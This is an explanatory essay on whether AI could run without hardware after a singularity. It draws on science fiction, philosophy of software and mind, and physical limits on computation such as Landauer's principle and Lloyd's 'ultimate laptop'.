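# Whether AI can evolve beyond its hardware after a technological singularity

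## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and software needs something to run on. Present AI systems run on specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Some science fiction and futurist writing describes a later stage in which AI has improved so much that it no longer needs an ordinary machine, or any machine at all. The boldest form of the claim is that AI has already gone through a technological singularity, a supposed turning point in technological progress, and has since evolved beyond its hardware.

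The claim has two parts. The first is that AI software no longer depends on the physical machines that used to run it. The second is that technology has already crossed a threshold, the singularity. Some authors define this threshold by the speed of progress, and others by the moment when machines outthink people. Those who repeat the claim rarely say which definition they mean.

The historical claim and the hardware claim could each be true without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. An AI far more capable than any person might still need a building full of chips, which would make the historical claim true and the hardware claim false. The reverse is harder to picture, but it would be the case if an ordinary program somehow ran without a machine and there had been no turning point in history. The word "since" also hints that crossing the threshold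 brought about the independence, and that needs a separate argument.

### Hardware, software and compute

Hardware is the physical equipment that stores and carries out a computation, including chips, memory, cables, and power and cooling systems. Software is the instructions and data that determine which computation the equipment carries out. The same chips can play chess or forecast the weather, depending on the software.

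In most modern AI, the important part of the software is a neural network. This is a very large calculation that takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. The weights determine how the network responds, and training sets them, rather than engineers entering them by hand. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a training program takes a passage of text, has the network predict the next word or piece of a word, and compares the prediction with the actual text. It then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next passage.

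After training, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The machine turns a user's text into numbers, passes them through the network and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes about two operations per weight for each piece of text, and training it takes about six. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion operations for every piece of text it produces, and training it on 10 trillion pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴. At two bytes each, the weights fill a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a handheld drive. The file does nothing until someone loads it into powered chips, and even when idle it is stored as electric charges or magnetised spots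 in a physical object.

### What "evolve" can mean

Like the rest of the claim, the word "evolve" is loose, and it can mean at least three things. In *After Life* (1989), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec used "evolution" in two senses within three sentences. The first was Darwinian evolution, a process of blind chance that makes progress because its many mistakes die out and its few successes are copied. The second was learning, which he called "a faster kind of evolution" that keeps its information in the changeable connections between cells. A third possible meaning is deliberate redesign, which neither of these covers.

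Evolution by variation and selection needs a population of copies that differ from one another, partly by chance. The ones that do better leave more copies. Little of present AI development works this way. Researchers sometimes use evolutionary search, in which a program produces many variants of a piece of code, scores them and builds the next round from the best. But ordinary neural network training adjusts a single network, and the training program calculates the direction of each correction instead of trying random variants and keeping the best.

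Redesign means that an engineer or another AI examines a system and builds a better one. This sense fits present systems best. Engineers change the network's structure, the training data or the training method, train new weights and release the result as a successor, and they use AI tools for part of the work.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), "evolving" means learning while in use. Samantha, a computer operating system, tells Theodore, the user who falls in love with her, that she grows through her experiences. TV Tropes' page *her (2013)* reproduces the line: "in every moment I'm evolving, just like you". Most present systems don't learn this way. A chatbot can draw on what a user wrote earlier in the conversation, and some products save notes for the next one, but the model's weights do not change as people use it. If the developer later trains the model on those conversations, that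 change is a redesign. Researchers are working on models that keep adjusting their weights in use, so future systems may learn as Samantha does.

In all of these senses, the computation changes, but the new computation may need as much hardware as the old one. This is true even when "evolve" is meant most literally. Paula Murphy's *You Feel Real to Me, Samantha* (2017), a scholarly article on Jonze's film, classes Samantha as "artificial life". According to the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, the goal of artificial life research is to "evolve intelligence within the machine through pathways found by the 'creatures' themselves", so even this kind of evolution takes place inside the machine.

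### Minds that leave matter behind

An early and much-read version of the idea that a machine could evolve beyond its hardware is Isaac Asimov's short story *The Last Question*, first published in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956, according to Telltale Books' page of the same name. The story follows a line of computers over some ten trillion years. The first, Multivac, has a face that stretches for miles. Molecular valves later replace transistors, and a machine more complicated than Multivac fits into a metal rod just under the ceiling of a family spaceship, where it draws energy from distant power stations. The Galactic AC is a thousand feet across. People can see only a two-foot-wide globe of the Universal AC, and by then each machine designs and builds its successor without human involvement. The last machine, the Cosmic AC, is in hyperspace, outside ordinary space, and is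 "made of something that was neither matter nor energy".

Until the Cosmic AC, the story is about hardware getting better, and part of that progress resembles the real history of computing. The story then jumps to the Cosmic AC without explaining what its new substrate is or how a machine made of matter could build with it. Asimov writes that the question of the machine's size and nature no longer had meaning in terms that people could grasp. But the Cosmic AC is still made of something, so it has an exotic substrate rather than none. No single step in the series marks a threshold, except perhaps the point at which human designers drop out.

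In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, alien travellers who begin as flesh and blood move first their brains and then their thoughts alone into metal and plastic. Eventually they learn to store knowledge in the structure of space and to keep their thoughts in "frozen lattices of light". They become creatures of radiation, "free at last from the tyranny of matter", and in the next paragraph they turn themselves into pure energy. A physicist would object that light and energy belong to the physical world too, and that energy is a property of physical things, not a substance that something could be made of. Clarke's aliens have given up matter only in the narrow sense of atoms, and they still have a physical medium. Clarke does not explain how light could be frozen into a lattice or what would hold a pattern together in "pure energy".

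Futurists mostly expected machines to turn more matter into hardware rather than do without it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec expects organisations of ever more intelligent robots to spread through space and transform what they occupy. As the undeveloped frontier shrinks, competitive success comes to depend on "using already available matter and space in ever more refined and useful forms", a process he compares to miniaturisation. In his later essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, this continues until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". Moravec's description is closer to using more and more of the available matter for thinking than to replacing matter with thought, though "converted" can suggest the latter on a quick reading. These phrases don't specify how finely matter can be organised before it reaches a physical limit.

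Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, drew a similar picture in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the last of his six epochs, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe for computation. He left open how quickly that could happen, because it depends on whether anything can get around the limit set by the speed of light. Both men are natural sources for the idea that AI will outgrow its present machines, but neither man's picture supports the idea that it will stop needing machines. If anything, they suggest that AI will need more and more hardware until it has used up everything within reach.

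The wording closest to the modern claim comes from the film *Her*. For most of the film, Samantha, an operating system, has no body but still depends on hardware. She tells a small girl that she lives inside a computer, as Murphy notes, and she takes comfort in the thought that she and Theodore are both made of matter. Then one day Theodore's device cannot find her. In Jonze's screenplay, she later explains that she had shut down for an update, and that she and a group of other operating systems had written an upgrade "that allows us to move past matter as our processing platform". Murphy quotes the same words from the film.

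Theodore replies, "We? We who?", and the conversation then turns to the 8,316 others Samantha is talking to and the 641 she is in love with. Nobody asks what does the processing now. The screenplay also doesn't explain how a mind that has supposedly left matter behind can still vibrate the loudspeaker in Theodore's phone, through which Samantha tells him the news. When all the operating systems depart some days later, she speaks of a place "not of the physical world" and says it would be hard to explain where she is going.

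Critics have interpreted the departure in opposite ways. Murphy reads it as a lesson about the importance of matter, since communication with people ends once the systems give up their material footing. She calls the scenario "clearly" fantastical and cites Hayles's reminder that "for information to exist, it must always be instantiated in a medium". Hilary Bergen (2014), in *Moving "Past Matter"*, sees the departure as a liberation that gives Samantha an independence impossible for Theodore. Bergen also writes that Samantha must leave *in order to* move past matter, but in the screenplay the upgrade comes several scenes before the farewell, and Samantha never says that one caused the other. The link to the singularity also comes from commentary. Booker Horror's page on *Her* likens the systems' evolution to "The Singularity" and describes them as moving on to a higher plane of existence.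 The film's own dialogue explains neither the singularity nor the move beyond hardware.

These stories all leave out the crucial step for a literary reason. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Transcendence* reports a general consensus in the genre that transcended beings are beyond comprehension, and adds that transcendence is a convenient way to end a story that can't escalate any further. The novelist Alfred Bester told an interviewer that a writer who has built to a climax has no way to finish it off "except mystic". Iain M. Banks's novels use the verb "to Sublime" for this transition, and Banks too says little about what comes after. Because writers leave the mechanism out for such reasons, their stories aren't evidence that it is possible or impossible. Anyone who borrows their vocabulary to describe real systems has to supply the mechanism.

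### Three tests

People who argue about AI and its hardware often misunderstand each other because some are asking what the words mean while others are asking what the newest systems can do. It helps to ask three questions separately, in a fixed order.

The first test is whether the claim is coherent, meaning that it has a clear meaning and doesn't contradict itself. "This program is running on a computer and on no computer" fails this test, and no discovery could make it true. The second test is whether the known laws of physics permit what the claim describes. The third is whether the claim is true of the systems that exist in October 2026. A claim that fails one test also fails the later ones, but many claims pass one test and fail the next.

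A phone that runs forever without being charged, drawing its energy from nowhere, is coherent but physically impossible. The description is easy to understand and contains no contradiction, but such a phone would violate the conservation of energy. We can therefore know that nobody owns one without checking the phones now on sale.

Hayles's sentence about information and its medium can be read in two ways, which give different reasons why Samantha's upgrade fails. If "information" means a pattern in some medium, then information without a medium is a contradiction in terms, and the upgrade is incoherent. If the sentence instead states a fact about our universe, the upgrade is coherent but physically impossible, and someone who doubts the physics may still hope for it. Which reading is right depends on what it takes for one thing to run on another.

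## In what senses does software depend on hardware?

The claim that a program no longer needs its hardware could mean that it has moved to another computer, that it runs on any kind of chip, or that it runs on nothing at all. Only the last meaning matches what Samantha says about moving past matter. But people often support it with evidence that programs can move between machines, so it helps to list each thing software might need and what would show that it doesn't need it.

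### Six things that software might need

| What the software might need | Example | What would show that it doesn't need this |
|---|---|---|
| Some physical device | A chatbot answers a question | The computation continues while no physical system anywhere carries it out |
| One particular device | An accounting program starts only if it finds one computer's serial number | Someone destroys that computer, and a copy of the program carries on elsewhere |
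| A type of chip | A game comes in a version for one family of processors | The same version runs on a processor from another family |
| Hardware for speed and ability | A language model fits into the memory of a large server but not of a phone | The model answers as quickly and as well on much weaker hardware |
| More hardware for further progress | A developer needs a bigger data centre to train a better model | New models keep getting better while the stock of hardware stays the same |
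| Power, repair and manufacture | A data centre draws electricity from the grid, and its staff replace failed disks | The system runs indefinitely with no energy, spare parts or new chips from any source |

Usually, a particular version of a program depends on one type of chip, but the program as a whole does not. In *What is Software?*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1988) names two requirements that a program must meet before a machine can read it. The physical requirement concerns the medium, since a machine that reads magnetic disks cannot read punched cards. The grammatical requirement concerns the code. Each type of processor has its own instruction codes, and a program in the wrong codes crashes at once. Developers usually write in a programming language rather than in these codes, and a program called a compiler translates their work into the codes for one type of chip. To move to another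 type, they compile the program again, sometimes after rewriting parts of it.

Speed is much harder to carry over to different hardware. In principle, a clerk could run a language model with pencil and paper, so the model does not need chips. But the clerk, pencil and paper are physical too. With a model of 100 billion weights, a clerk who did one operation per second without stopping would take more than 6,000 years to produce the first word or part of a word. A model that slow would have lost nearly all its useful abilities.

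The power row describes a dependence on physical resources, not on people. An AI that ran its own solar farm, repair robots and chip factory would no longer need human electricians, but it would need electricity and parts as much as before.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. When a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them, the model survives the loss of any one computer, but each copy still uses power whenever it runs. If software could run without a physical device, there would be no chips to power or replace, so most of the other needs would disappear too. But removing one of those other needs wouldn't remove the need for a device, since even a program that ran equally well on every chip would still need one to run on.

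### Some machine, but no particular machine

Philosophers have names for the difference between needing a particular machine and needing some machine. In specific (or rigid) dependence, one thing can't exist without another particular thing. Galton (2016), in *On Generically Dependent Entities*, gives the example of a smile, which would be a different smile on another face, however similar the two looked. In generic dependence, a thing needs something of a certain kind, but no particular one. A queue needs people, but it can last all day while the people in it come and go. *Pride and Prejudice* needs at least one copy, but it doesn't matter which.

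In Galton's notation, □ means "necessarily", → means "if … then" and ∃ means "there is at least one":

- Specific: □(Exists(a) → Exists(b)). Necessarily, if a exists, then b exists.
- Generic: □(Exists(a) → ∃x G(x)). Necessarily, if a exists, then there is at least one thing of kind G.

Definitions of this type have a known flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* points out that if numbers exist necessarily, these definitions imply that any two numbers depend on each other for their existence, which seems wrong. The flaw matters little here, because no chip exists necessarily. The word "necessarily" can still be read in the same two ways as Hayles's remark about information and its medium.

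Galton also divides generic dependence into varieties, and large AI systems show two of them at once. A popular chatbot runs as many copies side by side and, like a poem, needs only one of them to exist. A human body needs trillions of carbon atoms together, though not any particular ones. Similarly, a single running copy of a large model often needs several chips together because the model is too big for one chip's memory. The copy stops if one of those chips fails and is not replaced.

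Galton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Amie Thomasson between needing something in order to come into existence and needing it in order to continue existing. A person needs parents to come into existence but can outlive them. Similarly, a model's weights depend on the computers that trained them, but once a copy exists elsewhere, the owner can scrap those computers. Even ordinary software can therefore outlive the hardware that produced it.

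The mistake to avoid is to argue that because there is no particular machine that a program needs, it needs no machine. Let W(m, s) mean that in possible situation s the program runs without using machine m. The premise and the conclusion then differ only in the order of "every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

- ∀m ∃s W(m, s). For every machine, there is a possible situation in which the program runs without that machine.
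- ∃s ∀m W(m, s). There is a possible situation in which, for every machine, the program runs without that machine.

Even if a program can do without any particular computer, it doesn't follow that it can do without all computers. Suppose that A and B are the only computers there could be, and that the program can run on either. It can do without A, because it can run on B, and without B, because it can run on A. But it can't run without at least one of them.

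Logicians call this the quantifier-shift fallacy. The University of Washington student handout *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers* illustrates it with "everyone likes someone", which doesn't imply that there is someone whom everyone likes. The reverse inference is valid, since a program that could run without any machine would need no particular one.

Thomas Aquinas seems to have made a similar slip in one of his proofs of God's existence. Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* reconstructs the step as a move from "everything fails to exist at some time" to "at some time everything fails to exist". Extra premises can rescue part of the argument. If there are finitely many things, none of them ever comes back and no new ones appear, then one day nothing will be left. The same reasoning applies if a thousand machines break down one after another, with no repairs or replacements, and a program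 moves to a working machine each time. Surviving the first 999 breakdowns proves that the program didn't need any particular one of those machines, but it stops at the thousandth because there is no machine left to run it.

### What kind of thing is software?

"Software" can refer to several things, and they don't all need hardware in the same way. The philosopher Nurbay Irmak distinguishes four of them in *Software is an Abstract Artifact* (2012). An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for reaching a goal, regardless of the language used to write it. The program text expresses those instructions in a programming language. A copy is a physical arrangement inside a device, such as a pattern on a disk, that disposes the device to behave in certain ways. An execution is the physical process in which the device actually behaves that way.

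In a language model, the algorithm is the scheme of multiplications and additions, including the weights as numbers. The text is the code and the written list of weights. The charges on a drive are a copy, and the electrical activity in the chips as they compute a reply is an execution.

Irmak argues that software is an abstract artifact, much like a piece of music. It has no location, but people create it at a certain time, and it can cease to exist. Irmak distinguishes software from its executions, copies, text and algorithm. Turning off a computer ends an execution of Windows 7 but doesn't destroy Windows 7, and breaking a disc destroys only a copy. The Firefox browser has different texts for Windows and Macs. People still call a program the same one after an update changes its algorithm.

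On Irmak's account, a program ceases to exist only when its authors and all its copies are gone, nobody remembers it and no machine will ever run it again. His example is NIM, a game that the British company Ferranti created in 1951 for a computer that could play nothing else. If all trace and memory of NIM vanished, the game would no longer exist, and a programmer who later hit on the same algorithm would have written a new game. These conditions are perhaps too generous, since an author who has completely forgotten a program would still keep it in existence, but even under them software can't survive the loss of everything that carries it.

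An algorithm could more plausibly exist without hardware. Irmak assumes, without argument, that algorithms are eternal mathematical objects, as many philosophers think numbers are. If so, the algorithm of every future AI existed before there were computers. But an eternal mathematical object has no location and causes nothing to happen, so it can't answer a question or improve itself.

Other philosophers disagree about whether software is abstract, physical or both. Irmak attributes the intuition that it has a dual nature, both symbolic and physical, to James Moor's "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978) and to Timothy Colburn, who called software a "concrete abstraction". Irmak objects that this is a contradiction if "concrete" means in space and time and "abstract" means outside them. A simpler explanation for the intuition may be that people use the word "software" for the algorithm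 in some sentences and for a copy in others.

Suber holds that software is simply pattern. To him, a program that needs more memory than any existing computer has is still software, because someone could in principle build a machine to run it. He accepts that this makes everything with a definite structure software, including hardware. Irmak replies that clouds have patterns but aren't patterns, and that such a broad definition puts Microsoft Word in the same category as the skin of a coral snake. Eric Steinhart argues instead, in *The Existence of Software*, that software objects are physical and have locations, as a computer virus does. The media theorist Friedrich Kittler went furthest in this direction in his essay "There Is No Software", where he observed that most written text now exists only in the transistor cells of computer memories.

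The disagreement matters less for the question of what software can do. Suber has one of the most abstract views of what software is, but he explains instructions to a machine as physical causes, like a small gear turning a large one. He imagines a disk that holds two editing programs, each able to erase the other. Which one does the erasing depends on which is running, not on the pattern of either, because the program that isn't running is only data to the one that is.

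A program's text can exist on paper or in someone's memory without a computer, and a copy on disk can sit unused for years. An algorithm may not need a physical form at all. But whichever of these counts as the software, only the running process answers questions, writes code or helps to design a better AI, and a running process is a physical event. Whether there could be a non-physical running process depends on what it takes to carry out a computation.

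### The same mind in different materials

People who think that AI could leave its hardware behind often appeal to substrate independence, the thesis that the same computation, or the same mind, can exist in different physical materials. Its main philosophical source is a 1967 argument by Hilary Putnam against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, despite having very different nervous systems. If pain were identical to one kind of physical and chemical state, all these animals would have to share that state, and so would any robot or Martian that could feel pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. Philosophers call a mental state "multiply realisable" if different physical states can produce it.

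The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* separates two claims in Putnam's example, a weaker one about what could have a mental state (multiple realisability) and a stronger one about what actually does (multiple realisation). If octopuses feel pain, they are actual cases, while Martians are only possible ones. Someone can therefore accept that a silicon chip could support a mind without believing that any chip does now.

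Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. He thought that one kind of mental state could have so many different physical bases that no single law of physics would match a law of psychology. But he distinguished this from a weaker thesis, token physicalism, which is compatible with his argument. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, or individual occurrences. Likewise, two people who believe that it is raining share a type of belief, but each has their own token of it. According to token physicalism, every such token is a physical event, even if the two brains do different things. So Putnam and Fodor's argument gives no reason to expect a thought without a physical basis. In Galton's terms, it replaces specific dependence on one kind of brain state with generic dependence on some suitable physical state.

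Critics have mostly questioned how much the argument proves about reduction, meaning the explanation of psychology by physical science. David Lewis compared pain to the winning lottery number, which can be 61 one week and 03 the next. Pain could likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, without contradiction. Jaegwon Kim concluded that psychology may reduce to physical science separately for each type of nervous system. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (1999) also rejects the claim that reduction fails if a mental state can have many physical bases.

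Temperature is a common example in this debate. In a gas, it is the average energy of the moving molecules. Physicists describe it differently in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place. Even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. The same property can therefore exist with or without ordinary matter, but a vacuum's temperature comes from radiation, which is also physical.

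Ned Block and Fodor pointed out that ordinary devices such as mousetraps are also multiply realisable. A mousetrap can be made of wood and wire or of plastic, and it can snap shut or drop a cage, but it must be made of something, and not every material will work. Suber notes that the shape of an L-shaped steel brace is easy to reproduce in rye bread. The bread brace wouldn't hold up a shelf. Software survives a change of material better than a brace does, because a correct copy of a program gives the same outputs on any machine that can carry out its steps. But how fast the outputs arrive and how much energy they take still depend on the material, as in the example of the clerk with the pencil.

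### Consciousness and ability

Some philosophers and scientists reject substrate independence for minds, or at least for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following written rules for matching symbols. His answers would look fluent to readers outside, although he wouldn't understand a word. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and that brains produce minds through biological powers that a computer doesn't gain just by running a program.

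Supporters of integrated information theory reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They identify consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a physical system affect one another as a unified whole. In their view, consciousness therefore depends on a machine's physical wiring. A conventional computer could simulate a human brain in every detail and have hardly any consciousness, while a machine wired differently could give the same answers and be highly conscious.

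The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a recent biological version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. A standard digital computer works step by step on separate symbols, and only the order of the steps matters to the computation. In a brain, exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and freely spreading chemicals may matter too. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require particular material properties. Seth thinks consciousness probably belongs only to living systems, but he allows that life need not be based on carbon and that AI could become a better candidate for consciousness as it becomes more like a brain or an organism.

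Functionalists, who think a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, have answers to each of these arguments. They reply to Searle that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese.

In another functionalist argument, associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive the same signals. The person goes on speaking and acting as before. If consciousness depended on the biological material, it would have to fade or vanish while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. The argument also has some force against integrated information theory. But it works only if a chip could reproduce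 everything about a neuron that affects the rest of the brain, and the fields and spreading chemicals that Seth describes are a reason to doubt that this would be simple.

*Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that Seth shows how non-computational features of the brain could be essential for consciousness but offers no strong evidence that they are. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner is more sympathetic to Seth's approach but argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If a non-living machine can have them, they can't explain why only living things would be conscious. So far, the biological view is a good reason not to take computational functionalism for granted, but it doesn't show that functionalism is false.

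Under all of these positions, a mind still depends on hardware. If Seth or the integrated information theorists are right, a conscious AI would need more specific hardware than an unconscious one, while functionalism would allow it a wider choice.

The argument is also mostly about experience, while the claim that AI has evolved beyond its hardware is usually about ability. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about whether it feels like anything to be that system. A chess program can beat every human player whether or not it feels anything, so a biological theory of consciousness places no direct limit on how capable a silicon machine can become. But Seth adds that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary, and his biological theory is right, ordinary chips could not achieve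 those forms of intelligence, however good the software.

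## Could a computation run without matter?

"Without matter" can mean without atoms or without anything physical at all. Arthur C. Clarke's fictional aliens, who keep their thoughts in light, are without matter only in the first sense. Light carries energy, takes time to travel and pushes very slightly on whatever it hits, so a computer made of light would still have hardware.

Light already carries most long-distance data, as pulses in glass fibres, and engineers have built experimental chips that do part of a neural network's arithmetic with light. Both the fibres and the chips contain ordinary matter. In a computer, one signal must be able to change another, but two beams that cross in empty space pass through each other with almost no effect. Engineers therefore send the light through glass, crystals or silicon, whose atoms let one beam influence another. Matter also keeps the light in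 place.

Future computers may need much less matter than today's. But some physical limits apply to every device, whatever it is made of, and they give an idea of how much physical support a computation needs.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a lower limit on the heat that a computer gives off when it erases information. A one-bit memory is in one of two states, 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. But according to the basic laws of physics, two different starting states of an isolated system never lead to exactly the same final state, so the difference between "it was 0" and "it was 1" has to survive somewhere. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise, the difference ends up in the random motion of molecules, which warms the surroundings.

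The minimum heat is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Physicists took half a century to test this directly because the amount of heat is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a one-bit memory made of a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. To erase the bit, the experimenters lower the barrier between the wells, push the particle towards one side and raise the barrier again. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that they can calculate the heat from the particle's path and the forces on it. Slower erasure produced less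 heat, but the average levelled off at Landauer's value.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer confirmed Landauer's limit in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), with a method that avoids measuring tiny amounts of heat. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test on small magnets, which are closer to real computer memory. The heat agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

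Present AI chips use far more energy than this. Nvidia rates its B200, a chip in wide use in AI data centres, at about 1,000 watts and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A watt is one joule per second, so each operation takes

1,000 ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

about 150 million times Landauer's figure for one bit. That comparison is a little unfair to the chip, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many steps on single bits. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the gap shrinks to about 150,000. On the same guess, a model with 100 billion weights, which needs 200 billion operations for each piece of text, would use at least 0.0000006 joules per piece. On the B200 it uses about 0.09 joules at the rated speed, and more in practice, because the chip often waits for data.

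Engineers could therefore make conventional chips far more efficient before reaching this limit. Cooling the chip to 3 kelvin would lower the limit a hundredfold, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because you can work out the input from the output. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses some information.

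Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation with reversible operations alone. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate loses no information, because applying it a second time restores the original bits.

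A long reversible computation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate energy. Bennett proposed copying the answer into blank memory and then running the computation backwards, which returns all the intermediate bits to their starting values. This requires more memory and about twice as many steps.

Experiments support the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which electric charge moved through a resistor without erasing any known information and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2. Engineers have also built reversible circuits that waste less energy than conventional ones.

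Reversible computing is probably the closest that known physics comes to computing without using energy. But a physical system still has to hold the three bits of a Toffoli gate and flip the third when the first two are 1. Real devices also make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. An AI on reversible chips might need very little electricity, but it would stop if someone destroyed the chips.

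### Limits on speed and memory

Even a computer that wastes no energy has to contain some. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a certain minimum time to change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this time is at least

t = πħ / 2E,

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Each joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ steps per second. The computer doesn't have to use the energy up, but it has to have it. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly. As E approaches zero, the time for one step grows without limit, so a computer with no energy above that level would never take its first step.

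The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a volume of one litre, counting all the energy in its mass, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. With no energy or no size, the limit is zero. Bekenstein's bound comes from theoretical work on black holes, and nobody has tested it directly, so it is less secure than Landauer's. Both the speed limit and the memory limit apply to light and other fields as well as to atoms.

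In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd uses physical limits to work out the best possible one-kilogram computer, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the Margolus–Levitin limit gives the maximum speed for that energy. The computer's maximum memory depends on its form.

| One-kilogram computer | Memory in bits | Operations per second |
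|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus | About 10²⁵ | About 10⁴⁰ |
| Hot radiation in a volume of one litre | About 2 × 10³¹ | About 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| A black hole | About 4 × 10¹⁶ | About 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The radiation computer may be the closest thing in physics to Clarke's creatures of light. Lloyd models its memory as a gas of photons, the particles of light, at almost 600 million kelvin. He compares it to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". At that temperature, the radiation is close to producing electrons and their antiparticles, so it may not stay free of matter. Even if the computer made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors while it ran at full speed would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run more slowly.

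A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether its radiation would contain a readable answer, since finding out would require a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will reach these limits. Even the version made of ordinary matter would do more than 10²⁴ times as many operations per second as a B200, although he counts simple steps on bits and Nvidia counts arithmetic on longer numbers. Physics therefore allows AI to run on much faster hardware than present chips, but every computer in the table still has energy, size and temperature.

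### Does a rock run every program?

Some philosophers have argued that nearly any object carries out every computation. If so, an AI would need no special hardware and could run on a rock. Whether they are right depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement an abstract computation.

On the simplest account, a physical system performs a computation if it goes through states that someone can match to the states of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If someone labels its first and third temperatures "0" and its second and fourth "1", the rock goes through 0101, the same sequence as a circuit that keeps flipping its own output.

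Putnam, whose argument about octopuses and Martians had helped popularise substrate independence, generalised this trick in 1988 to attack the view that minds are computations. He considered finite-state automata, machines with a limited list of states and rules for which state follows which. Suppose one of them alternates between A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing a rock, so between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can call its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and its states during the other minutes "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence, including that of an automaton with a mind, if there could be one. Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running WordStar, an early word processor.

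Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only the record of a single run. A program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If a WordStar user types "b" instead of "a", a different letter appears on the screen. Chalmers therefore requires a real implementation to follow all of the program's rules, including those a particular run never uses. Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03.

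Chalmers then shows that this requirement isn't strict enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can satisfy it for every automaton that takes no input. The clock takes the object through one sequence of states, and each new dial setting gives another sequence, which can be matched to automaton states that have not yet come up. The problem also affects automata with inputs and outputs. For example, a program might test whether a number is prime and then output 0 whatever the result. A simple device that always outputs 0 would count as running that program if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

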